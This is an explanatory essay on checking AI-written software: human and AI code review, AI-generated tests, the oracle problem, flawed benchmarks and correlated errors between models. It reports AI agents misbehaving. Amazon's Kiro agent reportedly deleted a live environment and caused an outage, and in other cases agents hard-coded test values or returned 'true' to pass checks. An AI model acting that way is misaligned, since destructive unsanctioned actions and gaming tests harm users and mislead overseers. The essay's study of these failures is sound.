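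Findings also differ on whether AI-written changes are merged faster. In public GitHub repositories, Agarwal and colleagues found that agents' changes took less time to merge than people's in every month they examined. At the firm with the doubling target, AI-written changes took about 20 per cent longer from first human review to merging than other changes of the same size by the same author in the same month. Skipped reviews may explain the difference. On GitHub, agents' changes are more likely than people's to be merged without any review, although that gap has been narrowing.

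### Has the software got worse?

If reviewers were missing many more faults, developers would have to undo more changes after merging them. At the firm with the doubling target, the share of changes that undid an earlier one fell slightly. He et al. read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but caution that the measure misses many kinds of defect. The total number of faults could still have grown with the number of changes, since each developer was undoing about 1.4 times as many changes as before. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6 times, faster than changes overall, but the data do not show whether the bugs were new or old.

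The Harvard study found no significant change in bug reports per developer. Woodruff concludes that reviewers are catching the extra faults and sending the code back, which fits the increase in revisions. But bug reports can come years late, as the midpoint bug showed, and most firms have used coding agents for less than two years.

Survey findings are slightly less encouraging. DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, surveyed nearly 5,000 professionals in 2025, and 59 per cent said AI improved the quality of their code (dig.watch, *AI transforms software development according to DORA 2025 report*). But the same research linked AI adoption to less stable delivery as well as higher output (Sev, 2026, *AI doesn't fix your engineering org. It amplifies whatever's already there*). DORA's May 2026 report on the return on AI investment describes a dip in productivity over the first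 one to three months, and more disorder where review is weak (DevOps Paradox, 2026, *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says*).

In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 40 per cent of developers said they encountered subtly incorrect code more often than before AI, and 26 per cent said less often. However, developers also reported that changes more often came with a description that gave the reviewer enough context, and that they saw the same kinds of mistakes less often when reviewing. Evidence that the author had tested a change adequately might have made reviewing easier, but two in five developers said it was missing at least half the time. As many developers thought this had become more common as thought it had become less common.

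### Teams that no longer read everything

StrongDM's ban on human review is still unusual. Newman and colleagues name OpenAI as another company that has built software using agents with little or no human involvement. At the other extreme, guidelines at OWASP, a software security non-profit, and Debian, a volunteer project that maintains a version of Linux, require a person to review every change.

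Between these positions, some teams decide who reviews a change based on its risk. CodeRabbit's chief executive, Harjot Gill, told Kerner that most of the company's low-risk changes go out with no human review. Instead, the company tracks the defects each engineer introduces. Engineers who ship risky changes without asking for a review must have a person review all their changes until their record improves. Gill would always have an engineer who owns the area review changes to payments, access rights, database structure or shared interfaces. This approach depends on someone recognising which changes are risky, but in the survey his company sponsored, 68 per cent of respondents said reviewers did not consistently know which changes needed closer attention.

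Other companies give AI reviewers a narrow job. Datadog, which makes tools for monitoring software, handles nearly 10,000 changes a week. Its AI reviewer looks for faults that could cause an outage, such as a missing time limit on a request, and ignores style, according to AAIF, an industry body associated with the Linux Foundation. A Place for Mom, which helps families find care for older people, puts changes through ten stages of review by AI agents. It merged 2,822 of the 3,478 changes its team produced over ten months on one platform.

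Spotify, which more than doubled the number of changes it merges each month, also strengthened the steps that follow review. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports changes to its testing, its monitoring of running software and its ability to roll back to the previous version. Good monitoring and rollback shorten the time a fault affects users, so a team can tolerate missing more faults before release. That is reasonable for faults such as a playlist failing to load, but rolling back the software does not undo a leak of passwords.

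### When AI causes an outage

In the best-known case, Amazon's coding agent Kiro reportedly deleted and rebuilt an entire live environment while working on an infrastructure problem. This caused a 13-hour outage of AWS Cost Explorer, which Amazon's cloud customers use to track their spending. LeadDev reports that Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls, while insiders said the agent had acted on its own. Both accounts can be true, because an agent can delete a live system only if someone has given it permission. Tighter limits on the agent's permissions, or a rule that a person must approve any deletion, could have prevented the outage. Closer reading of code probably would not have, since the harm came from an action on a running system.

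The interviews by Newman and colleagues include a smaller case, closer to the kind of problem code review is meant to catch. An AI-written fix solved its intended problem but damaged the way most users view their mail, and the team noticed only after merging it. Interviewees said such changes pass their tests and look right to anyone who does not know the surrounding system well.

One company traced outages to AI-generated code and now requires a senior engineer to approve all such code, according to an engineer whom Chen and Stratton interviewed. Woodruff, who recounts this, rightly treats it as one anecdote from 21 interviews. The rule restores review by someone who knows the system, but it also gives more work to senior engineers, who are already the hardest to find.

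### Verification debt

Werner Vogels, Amazon's chief technology officer, uses the term "verification debt" for one problem with machine-written code. He argues that people who write code come to understand it as they write, but when a machine writes it, they have to build that understanding afterwards, during review. If they skip that step, they still have to do it when something breaks. Tom Finch, an engineering leader at the security firm Chainguard, uses the same term for the growing backlog of code that people are supposed to verify but cannot. A team could clear that backlog with better tests or proofs without anyone understanding the code.

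Like Osmani, Austin Brown, an engineer at A Place for Mom, worries about engineers having to repair code they do not understand. Brown calls this problem "comprehension debt". An engineer at the company can now finish in two hours what used to take two days. Newman and colleagues surveyed developers, and almost a quarter said that at least half the time, the author of a change could not explain or justify it. Forty-nine per cent thought this had become more common, and 26 per cent thought it had become rarer.

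Justin Megawarne, who runs a software consultancy, told LeadDev that most people did not understand their codebases before AI either. He thinks AI makes an old problem grow faster. If he is right, firms could use the old remedies, such as clear specifications and systems divided into parts small enough to understand. But before AI, at least the author had usually worked through each new piece of code.

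### Skills and jobs

Reviewers can only catch faults that they have the skill to recognise. Christian Kästner, a professor of software engineering at Carnegie Mellon University, asked students to fix a security flaw in an AI agent. Their coding assistant proposed an impressive-sounding protocol with two rounds of confirmation, but it did not work. About 80 per cent of the students lost marks because they believed it. The episode shows misplaced trust, but it does not establish that AI had weakened anyone's skills, because there was no comparison group without AI.

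He and colleagues cite research suggesting that sustained reliance on AI can erode the ability to evaluate and debug code, and that this ability remains concentrated among experienced developers. Code review used to pass on some of this ability. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 62 per cent agreed that their exchanges with authors felt less like mentoring than before, and 19 per cent disagreed. One interviewee felt like a "pass through" between AI models. If junior engineers neither write the code nor learn from the people who review it, firms may run short of people able to check the work in a few years, as Catalini and colleagues predict. The survey answers show that chances to learn are disappearing, but they don't measure any loss of skill that may follow.

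So far the need for checking has not visibly eliminated engineers' jobs or created many new ones. In the August version of their paper, Chen and Stratton found no significant effect of agents on employment. They could rule out falls of more than 2.9 per cent in a firm's total staff and more than 13.8 per cent in its engineers. Those limits are too loose to show what is happening to testers, because a firm where testers made up a tenth of the engineers could have dismissed every tester and stayed within the second limit. The rise in review labour shows that demand for checking has grown, but at these firms engineers who used to spend that time writing code have taken on much of the extra work.

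## Can AI do the testing?

A test needs an input and a way to tell whether the output is right. Coding agents can produce inputs quickly, writing and running thousands of tests in the time an engineer needs for a few. Judging the outputs is harder to automate, because the right answer often depends on what somebody wanted the program to do.

### Finding inputs that expose a fault

In an example-based test, a developer picks one input and writes down the output it should produce. A test of binary search might look for 5 in the list 2, 5, 9 and expect position 1, counting from zero. Coding agents now routinely write such tests. Each test covers a single case, so a set of them is limited by its author's ability to think of awkward cases.

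In property-based testing, the developer instead states a rule that should hold for every input, and a tool generates inputs to find one that breaks it. For binary search, the rule might be that any position the program returns contains the value being searched for. The developer doesn't have to write expected outputs, so the tool can try hundreds of lists. Developers use this method less than example-based tests, mainly because good rules are hard to think of.

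In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) gave that job to an agent. It ran on Claude Opus 4.1, a model from Anthropic, where most of the researchers worked. The agent read a software package's code and documentation, looked for properties that the code was meant to have, and wrote and ran tests for them. When a test failed, the agent considered whether the code or the test was at fault, and it wrote a report only if it concluded that the fault was in the code.

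The researchers ran the agent on 100 Python packages. It produced 984 bug reports for $5,474, or $5.56 each. Two of the researchers reviewed a random sample of 50 reports from the four-fifths that Claude rated highest. They judged that 56 per cent described real bugs and that 32 per cent were worth sending to the package's maintainers. Because the sample was small, the true share of real bugs in that group could be anywhere from 42 to 70 per cent, and the share among all 984 reports is probably lower. Claude's ranking was still useful, since 18 of the 21 reports it rated highest described real bugs. One of these bugs was in NumPy, a numerical library with more than 500 million downloads a month. NumPy sometimes returned negative numbers when sampling from a distribution that has none, and its maintainers accepted a fix.

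Fuzzing requires even less knowledge of what the program is for. A fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs and checks for crashes. Many fuzzers keep any input that reaches code no earlier input had reached, then alter it further to get deeper into the program. Someone has to write a harness, a short program that passes the fuzzer's inputs to the code under test, but a coding agent can do this. A fuzzer that checks only for crashes will miss wrong answers that don't crash the program.

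Neither method would likely have found the midpoint bug, because these tools normally generate small inputs, which run quickly. An AI that has read about the bug can specify a list long enough to trigger it.

### Testing the tests

If an AI has written a thousand tests, a team needs to know whether they are any good. A common measure is coverage, the share of the program's lines that the tests run. Coverage is easy to compute, but a test can run a line without checking its result.

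Mutation testing measures more directly what tests can detect. A tool puts a small fault in the program to make a "mutant", then runs the tests on it. If every test still passes, the tests have a gap. For example, a mutant of binary search might move `low` to the midpoint instead of to just above it. A test that searches for 2 in the list 1, 2 would expose this fault, because the search would never finish. Searching for the middle value of a three-element list would not expose it, because the program finds that value on the first try.

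Some mutants behave exactly like the original, so no test can expose them. The faulty and repaired midpoint formulas likewise give the same results on every list of up to 2^30 elements, so a team that tested only shorter lists could have caught every other mutant and still missed the midpoint bug.

AI can plant the faults and write tests to catch them. *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (2025) describes a system that repeatedly tells a model which mutants its tests have missed and asks for more tests. On two collections of small Java exercises, the tests caught 89.5 per cent of 1,144 mutants and 89.1 per cent of 1,900. They did better than tests from EvoSuite, an established tool that does not use a language model, and from a model without this feedback.

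Meta, which owns Facebook and WhatsApp, tried a similar approach on its own apps in late 2024. Foster, Harper and colleagues (2025), in *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta*, describe a system aimed at privacy bugs, which works roughly as follows:

1. A language model reads a piece of code and an account of an earlier privacy bug, then plants a similar bug in the code.
2. The system runs the existing tests and keeps the altered code only if they all pass, since otherwise the tests already guard against that bug.
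3. The model judges whether the alteration really changes what the code does.
4. The model writes a new test that passes on the original code and fails on the altered version.

From 10,795 pieces of code, the system made 9,095 alterations that existing tests did not detect. The model classified about half of these as changing the code's behaviour, and the system produced 571 new tests. Engineers at WhatsApp and Messenger reviewed tests from the system and accepted 73 per cent, but considered only 36 per cent relevant to privacy. Of the 571 tests, 277 covered no additional lines of code, so a team that judged tests by coverage alone would have discarded them.

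### The oracle problem

In the last of those steps, Meta tells the model that the original code is correct. If the original leaks a user's phone number, a test that expects the leak will pass. Such tests can warn developers when a later change alters what the program does, but they cannot show whether the original behavior was right.

The same difficulty arises whenever an AI derives tests from code. Suppose an AI runs binary search on a list of three copies of the value being searched for, gets position 1, and writes a test that expects that result. If users need the first copy, at position 0, the test passes while the program is wrong and fails once a developer corrects it. The Java system mentioned above repaired about half of the tests that failed at first. That makes sense if the code is known to be right, but if the program is faulty, the failing test may be correct, and changing it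 to pass removes the evidence of the bug.

Testers call the difficulty of finding a reliable test oracle the oracle problem. Some partial oracles need little knowledge of what users want. For example, a crash is almost always wrong, decoding an encoded file should give back the original, and the sine of π − x should equal the sine of x for every x. Checks like these catch many bugs, but a program can pass them all and still fail to do what users want.

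Maaz and colleagues ran into this limit even though they had told their agent to test only what the code claimed to do. The agent found that a function called `easter()`, in a package for handling dates, sometimes returned a date that was not a Sunday. The maintainers replied that this was intended, because the function can also use the older Julian calendar, though they agreed that it was confusing. People also found such questions hard. When the two researchers first scored the 50 reports separately, their agreement was only 0.31 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Someone who knows a package well would probably do better, but finding that person is part of the work of testing.

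A later system at Meta leaves people only the question that the AI cannot settle. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which tests risky code changes as engineers submit them. In its more successful version, a language model reads the change and its description, infers what the engineer intended, and lists ways it could go wrong. It then adds those faults to the old code and writes tests to catch them. The system runs these tests on the new code. If a test passes on the old code but fails on the new, the change has altered the program's behaviour, possibly by mistake.

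This happened for 7.9 per cent of the changes tested, about twice the rate of a simpler version that did not try to infer the engineer's purpose. A failure does not prove that there is a bug, because engineers often change code to make it behave differently. Automatic filters, some using AI, discarded likely false alarms, which cut the number of failures that people had to assess by about 70 per cent. The team then asked 41 engineers whether the change in behaviour was intended. Eight of them confirmed that it was a bug, and four of those bugs would have caused serious failures.

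The engineers who answered explained what they had intended. They did not have to write a test or search the code for the fault, and dismissing a false alarm took them a few minutes. A better model might infer more of their intentions from discussions and planning documents, which the first version did not read, but it could still be wrong when an engineer's real purpose is not written down. The eight confirmed bugs also can't be used to estimate how many the system missed.

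### When there is a program to compare with

The oracle problem is much easier when another program already does the same job correctly. In differential testing, a developer runs the new program and the existing one on the same inputs and investigates any difference in their outputs. The existing program can supply the expected output for millions of inputs that no person has looked at.

Programmers who rebuild the lost source code of an old video game have an unusually good way to check their work: they can compile the code and compare the result with the original game. If the two match byte for byte, they are the same program and will behave the same way on every input, which no sample of tests could establish. An AI agent can therefore keep trying without anyone judging its attempts. It will also reproduce the original's bugs, as the programmers intend.

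Anthropic's C compiler, from February 2026, shows both how far an AI can get with good tests and where those tests stop helping. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, the Anthropic researcher Carlini describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the compiler from scratch in two weeks, without internet access. The work cost just under $20,000 and produced 100,000 lines of code. The compiler passed 99 per cent of the tests in most of the compiler test suites he tried, and it could build a working version of the Linux operating system.

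The agents got stuck on Linux at first because all 16 would find the same bug, fix it and overwrite one another's work. Carlini solved this by using GCC, a mature and widely used C compiler, as a reference. His new test program compiled most of the Linux kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the new compiler, then checked whether the system worked. If it worked, the fault was not in the selected files. If it failed, the test program recompiled some of those files with GCC to narrow down the fault. This let each agent work on different bugs in different files. Some faults appeared only when the new compiler had compiled both files of a particular pair, and finding those took another round of searching.

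Carlini did not supervise the agents as they wrote the code, but he put most of his effort into their tests and working environment. He collected good test suites, watched for the agents' mistakes and designed new tests in response. He warns that the checker has to be nearly perfect, because otherwise Claude will solve the wrong problem. The $20,000 leaves out the cost of GCC and its test suites, which other people had built over decades, and a team writing a new kind of program would have no equivalent of either.

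De Moura is much less impressed, and writes that the compiler hard-codes values to satisfy its test suite and will not generalise. He concedes that property-based testing would probably catch that fault, but a system that works against any fixed set of tests can learn to pass them without being correct. StrongDM's team met the same specification gaming when its agents returned "true".

His general point is sound, but "will not generalise" is too strong for a compiler that can also build the database PostgreSQL and the video software FFmpeg. Willison reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler tools LLVM and Clang, reviewed the code and compared it to a "competent textbook implementation". Carlini lists serious limitations. The compiler fails on some projects, and the programs it produces run more slowly than GCC's, even with GCC's optimisation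 turned off. It also relies on GCC for one early stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, which he calls cheating. Towards the end of the project, new features and fixes often broke things that had worked before. Current models are well ahead of Opus 4.6 and might remove many of these faults, but a 99 per cent pass rate would still not be evidence about programs that nobody has tried.

### What passing the tests shows

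A failing test proves that the code is wrong only if the test is correct. Results from SWE-bench Verified show how often tests are wrong. The benchmark was for a long time the standard measure of how well AI could program, and it has 500 problems, each a real request or bug report from a public software project. An AI must change the code without seeing the tests, which come from the change that the project's developers made. Some tests check that the problem is fixed, and others check that everything else still works.

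In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on this benchmark. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of OpenAI's models had not solved consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 82 of them (59.4 per cent). At least 16 per cent of the whole benchmark was therefore flawed, even though expert engineers had screened it for such defects in 2024. In one case, the tests required a function name, `get_annotation`, that the description never mentioned. In another, the tests covered three bugs but the description covered only one.

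High scores were unreliable too, because models had seen some of the answers in training. GPT-5.2 produced the project's original fix exactly when given a short hint from one problem.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, it estimates that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Some of the tests check so little that an incomplete fix can pass. This was the fault human reviewers cited most often for 9.4 per cent of all tasks. A review by AI agents under a researcher's supervision reported it for 4.1 per cent. AI was therefore useful for auditing tests, but people reported this fault in more tasks.

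Even a sound set of tests checks only part of what a project's maintainers care about. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR asked four maintainers of three projects to review changes written by AI to solve SWE-bench Verified problems, without telling them which changes were AI-written. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. That figure is adjusted for the maintainers' inconsistency, because they also rejected 32 per cent of a set of human-written changes that the projects had accepted. Some objections concerned style, but others concerned faults that the tests had missed, such as damage to other parts of the program. The AI models had no chance to respond to comments, and they dated from 2024 and 2025, so newer models would probably do better.

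FrontierCode is an attempt to turn maintainers' standards into an automatic grade. Lu and colleagues at Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, had more than 20 open-source developers write tasks for projects they maintain. Each task took over 40 hours. For each one, the developer lists requirements that a change must meet to be accepted, and a submission that misses any of these scores zero. Otherwise, its score depends on how many of the listed requirements it meets, including lesser ones such as readability.

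Some of the grading methods address faults in older benchmarks. An AI can adjust the tests to fit the names used in a submission, so a solution can pass without using a specific name like `get_annotation`. An agent's own tests must also fail on the unfixed code, which shows that they detect the problem. For requirements that are harder to check mechanically, an AI compares the change with the maintainer's written instructions.

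One task was to add a function through which a program would print all its warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The user would see the same text, but the solution failed because the message would split in two if someone later changed the function to send warnings elsewhere. A test of the program's current behavior could not have found this fault.

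Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and stricter requirements. Many of the requirements cover things a careful engineer would do unasked, such as fixing the same bug in related code. Claude Opus 5.5 led at launch with 45.5 per cent, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8 per cent. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 49.1 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

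That score combines outright failures with partial marks, so it does not mean that maintainers would accept 49.1 per cent of the model's changes. Ordinary human work might not score 100 either. Cognition's reference solution differs from the change that the project originally accepted in 80 per cent of the tasks, and its audits often found subtle errors in the accepted changes. In one accepted change, an AI agent found a security flaw, which Cognition reported to the project after a person had confirmed it. FrontierCode suggests that machines can apply much of a maintainer's judgement once the maintainer has spelled it out. Forty hours is far too long to spend on every change, so teams would need reusable standards.

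### How many tests would be enough?

Suppose that the oracle is perfect and that a program has passed every test so far. Statistics can then put a limit on how often it fails, provided that the tests are a random sample of real use. If each use fails with probability *p*, the chance that *n* independent tests all pass is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with the results, set this chance to 5 per cent:

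- (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05
- *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3
- *p* ≈ 3 / *n*, because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small

Here ln is the natural logarithm. With no failures in *n* tests, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/*n*. If the true rate were higher, *n* passes in a row would happen less than 5 per cent of the time.

Three million passing tests would thus support a claim of at most one failure per million uses. That may be enough for a small company, but Meta's systems serve over 3.5 billion people a day. If each of them used a feature once, a one-in-a-million failure rate would affect 3,500 people daily.

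The midpoint bug shows how much the value of test results depends on sampling from real use. In a list of 1.1 billion different values, one search in 32 would have failed, so 95 random searches would have had a 95 per cent chance of exposing the bug. A billion successful searches of thousand-element lists would have shown that failures on such lists were extremely rare, but would have provided no evidence about longer lists.

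For software that runs continuously, testing is measured in hours rather than in number of tests. If failures occur at a constant rate *r* per hour, the chance of none in *T* hours is e^(−*rT*), which falls to 5 per cent when *T* is about 3/*r*. Aviation regulators set a target of about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours for an aircraft system. Showing that rate by testing alone would take about three billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years on one machine. A million machines could do it in about four months. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours, even if nobody changed the software.

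AI can help engineers accumulate those hours faster by writing the simulators and test programs that let many machines run at once. But the simulated flights must resemble real ones, including rare combinations of weather and equipment faults, and more computing does not guarantee that. AI can also find bugs in far fewer tests by aiming at likely weak points, as Meta's system does. Because those tests are not a random sample of use, passing them does not count towards *n*. They can give engineers good reason for confidence, but engineers cannot use the formula to convert that confidence into a failure rate.

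The calculation also applies only to the version of the program that was tested. Any change, including a fix for a bug found in testing, creates a new version with no test record. A team that merges ten AI-written changes a day would have to complete the three billion hours of testing after each change and before the next, unless it could show some other way that the earlier results still held.

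## Can an AI reviewer replace a human one?

A program's test record has to be built up again after every change, but a reviewer can concentrate on the lines that changed. Review is therefore an attractive job to give to AI, as long as the AI catches about as many faults as a person would and does not miss the same ones as the AI that wrote the code.

### What human reviewers catch

Estimating the share of bugs that reviewers catch requires data on the bugs they miss. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) searched the histories of about 100 popular open-source projects for bugs that developers had confirmed and fixed. Reviewers had caught about half of these before merging, and developers discovered the rest later. The split is rough because the researchers collected the two groups by different methods. It also leaves out bugs nobody has found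 yet, so human review probably catches less than half of all bugs, even in well-run projects.

According to older studies that Yang and colleagues cite, most of the problems people raise in code review concern how easy the code will be to maintain, rather than bugs. A smaller proportion of their comments are useful when a change is larger, and they struggle with faults that depend on code elsewhere in the program. Still, software tends to have fewer defects after release when more people help review it.

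Finding Heartbleed, which went undetected in OpenSSL for two years despite review, did not require such distant knowledge. The code used a length stated in an incoming message without checking it against the data that had arrived. Anyone could have read the faulty lines, but making code public does not guarantee that someone will read it closely.

Human reviewers also leave many smaller problems unmentioned. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review*, published in 2026, compared ChatGPT's comments on 179 code changes with those of human reviewers. It found that ChatGPT raised many issues the reviewers had not, and that about 40 per cent of these were meaningful, though someone would have had to read and dismiss the rest.

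### How many bugs AI reviewers find

Yang and colleagues used their collection of bugs to test AI reviewers. They restored each project to its state just before the faulty change, gave an agent the change and its description, and asked for a review without mentioning the bug. A panel of three AI models then judged whether any of the agent's top five comments identified the bug.

The best agent, running Claude Opus 5, found 71.9 per cent of the bugs in 1,000 changes. Reviewing each change cost $2.97 on average and took about ten minutes. Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier, found 47.7 per cent. Most of the researchers work at Microsoft, which sells AI code review, but they conclude that agents are not ready to work unsupervised.

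Opus 5 found 79.6 per cent of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2 per cent of those they had missed. If each group makes up half of the total, 100 known bugs divide up as follows:

| | AI caught | AI missed |
|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers caught | 40 | 10 |
| Human reviewers missed | 32 | 18 |

Together, people and AI would catch 82 of the 100 bugs. Dropping the human reviewers would lose 10 of those, while dropping the AI would lose 32. Both would miss the remaining 18, compared with about 14 if their misses were unrelated.

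The agents' detection of bugs fell by up to 25.5 per cent on two large private repositories at one company. Only 23 per cent of the bugs there were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46 per cent in the open-source projects, but that difference explains only a fifth of the fall in detection. Models may also have seen some of the public code and its later fixes in training, which could not have happened with the private code.

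Across six leading models, AI reviewers opened the file containing the bug in 96 per cent of reviews but identified the bug in only 56 per cent. Like human reviewers, they caught fewer bugs in larger changes and in changes that mixed several kinds of work.

*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) reports a much lower detection rate. The best systems tested found only about a third of 174 known bugs in Python projects. The study used older models, such as GPT-5.2, and its simplest set-up asked a model once to review the changed code. One commercial product, Gemini Code Assist, found 8.1 per cent of the bugs, although AI judges rated 78 per cent of its comments as useful. A team that chose a reviewer because its comments seemed sensible could therefore choose one that misses most bugs.

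### Wrong approvals and false alarms

A reviewer that objected to everything would catch every bug, so a detection rate means little without a false-alarm rate. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) measured both rates on 90 changes that AI agents had made to Django, a widely used web framework. All 90 had passed the original tests, but stricter tests and a recheck of every case showed that 55 were wrong.

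Claude Opus 5.5, on a high effort setting, approved 25 of the 55 wrong changes (45 per cent) and rejected 2 of the 35 correct ones (6 per cent). Each review cost about 12 cents. The smaller models Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 approved more of the wrong changes, as did Opus at lower effort. About one in six AI-written Django changes that pass the original tests is wrong. At that rate, accepting only the changes Opus approves would raise the share of correct changes from 83 to 91 per cent.

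These cases were hard because the original tests had already removed the obvious failures. Some may not have been failures, since an AI assessor judged that for 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the original request did not require what the stricter test checked. The assessor found a clear requirement in only six cases, and Opus approved one of those.

Across all models and settings, AI reviewers approved wrong changes 290 times. In 111 of those reviews, they described the defect that made the change wrong but decided that it did not justify a rejection. Whether they were right depends on what the person who made the request wanted, so part of this apparent failure of review is uncertainty about the specification. Two of the three researchers work at Trust My Bot, which uses AI reviewers as a gate for code, but their conclusion that none of the settings makes a strong gate does little to promote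 the company.

### What Mythos added

A vulnerability is a bug that an attacker can use, and an exploit is a working method of using it. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview was a leap forward at both finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) assesses the public evidence for each claim.

The evidence on AI's ability to exploit vulnerabilities is strong. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend when Epoch AI, a research organisation, combined about 15 security benchmarks. The evidence on AI's ability to find them is harder to interpret. Serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 organisations were 142 per cent above their 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic was also giving selected organisations up to $100 million of free usage to search their software,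 so earlier models might have found many of the same bugs with as much effort.

The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited library for transferring data, had already used several AI scanners before Mythos Preview found one more vulnerability, of low severity, and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview's advantage in discovery probably lies more in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which vulnerabilities matter.

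An AI reviewer can prove that a vulnerability is real by writing a working exploit, but someone still has to deal with the results. In Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026), a vulnerability researcher with early access to the model says that the hard part is now validating, ranking and fixing bugs without breaking anything, rather than finding them. And when a model reports no vulnerabilities, there is no exploit to confirm that it is right.

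### Why a second checker may add little

A reviewer that shares even some of the writer's blind spots lets through many more faults than one that shares none. If an AI makes a mistake in 5 per cent of its changes, 0.5 per cent of its changes are released with a fault when the reviewer misses 10 per cent of the mistakes, and 3 per cent when the reviewer misses 60 per cent.

The same reasoning applies to adding another reviewer. In the Django study, Opus at medium effort missed 26 of the 55 wrong changes and Haiku at high effort missed 28. Both missed 21 of them, whereas unrelated misses would have overlapped on only about 13. The table applies these rates to a writer that makes a mistake in 5 per cent of changes, and assumes that an objection from either reviewer is enough to block a change:

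| Reviewers | Mistakes missed | Changes released with a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Opus alone | 47% | 2.4% |
| Opus and Haiku, if their misses were unrelated | 24% | 1.2% |
| Opus and Haiku, as measured | 38% | 1.9% |

Adding Haiku would have reduced the number of faults released by only about a fifth. It would have halved the number if its misses had been unrelated to those of Opus. Some of the overlap in their misses may come from the disputed tests, since two good reviewers would both approve a change that did what the request asked.

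Engineers faced this problem long before AI. One proposal for making critical software reliable was to have separate teams write the same program and let the versions vote on each answer. The expected benefit depended on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Working separately, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program to decide whether radar readings justified launching a missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, and the researchers then ran all of them on a million more.

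Six of the programs never failed, and all but four gave the right answer more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million inputs, compared with about 126 expected if their failures had been independent. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed at once.

Some of the students had made the same mistake. For example, more than one remembered that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is zero, but forgot that they also do when it is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification was to blame, because researchers had already used and corrected it in an earlier experiment. Supporters of voting disputed the experiment, which used students and a single small problem. Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

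Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI. It used five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts produced a program that passed the 200 tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with about 115 expected. Many of the programs made the same geometrical error. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them.

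Using a different tool did not prevent this. Of 158 pairs of faulty programs from different tools, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs. Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. But one very poor program accounts for more than half of the 387, and without it the single-program average would have been about 173. Voting can correct for a fault in one program but not for a fault that two of the three share, and the worst group still failed 419 times.

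Studies of AI models as judges reach similar conclusions, although they did not involve code. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) calculates that a panel of nine models was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on the same 5.1 per cent of a set of language questions, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors overlap more between models from the same developer, and also between more accurate models.

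### Ways to make a checker more independent

The easiest option is to ask the same model again in a fresh session. Shen and colleagues had Opus repeat 20 of its high-effort reviews, and it gave the same verdict every time, though with so few repeats the true rate of changed verdicts could be as high as 16 per cent. Asking a model to criticise and revise its own review achieves more. In tests by Pereira and colleagues, every model found more bugs this way, with gains of about 3 to 13 percentage points. But Shen and colleagues cite evidence that models acting as judges tend to favour their own answers.

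The evidence that using a different model improves review is mixed. Yang and colleagues had one agent combine three separate reviews into one list. When all three reviews came from GPT-5.6 Sol, the list contained 68.0 per cent of the bugs that people had caught in review, compared with 65.6 per cent for one review. When the reviews came from three different models, the list contained 66.8 per cent. Asking GPT-5.6 Sol for a more comprehensive review brought the figure to 71.3 per cent, at about a quarter of the cost of either combination.

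*Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) draws the opposite conclusion, that teams should run review tools of different kinds. It cites as proof an engineer's trial of four AI tools on 146 changes. Of the places where at least one tool reported a problem, 93.4 per cent were flagged by only one tool and none by all four. But the trial compared what the tools reported. They could have reported different problems while all missing the same serious bug, and some of the reports were presumably false alarms.

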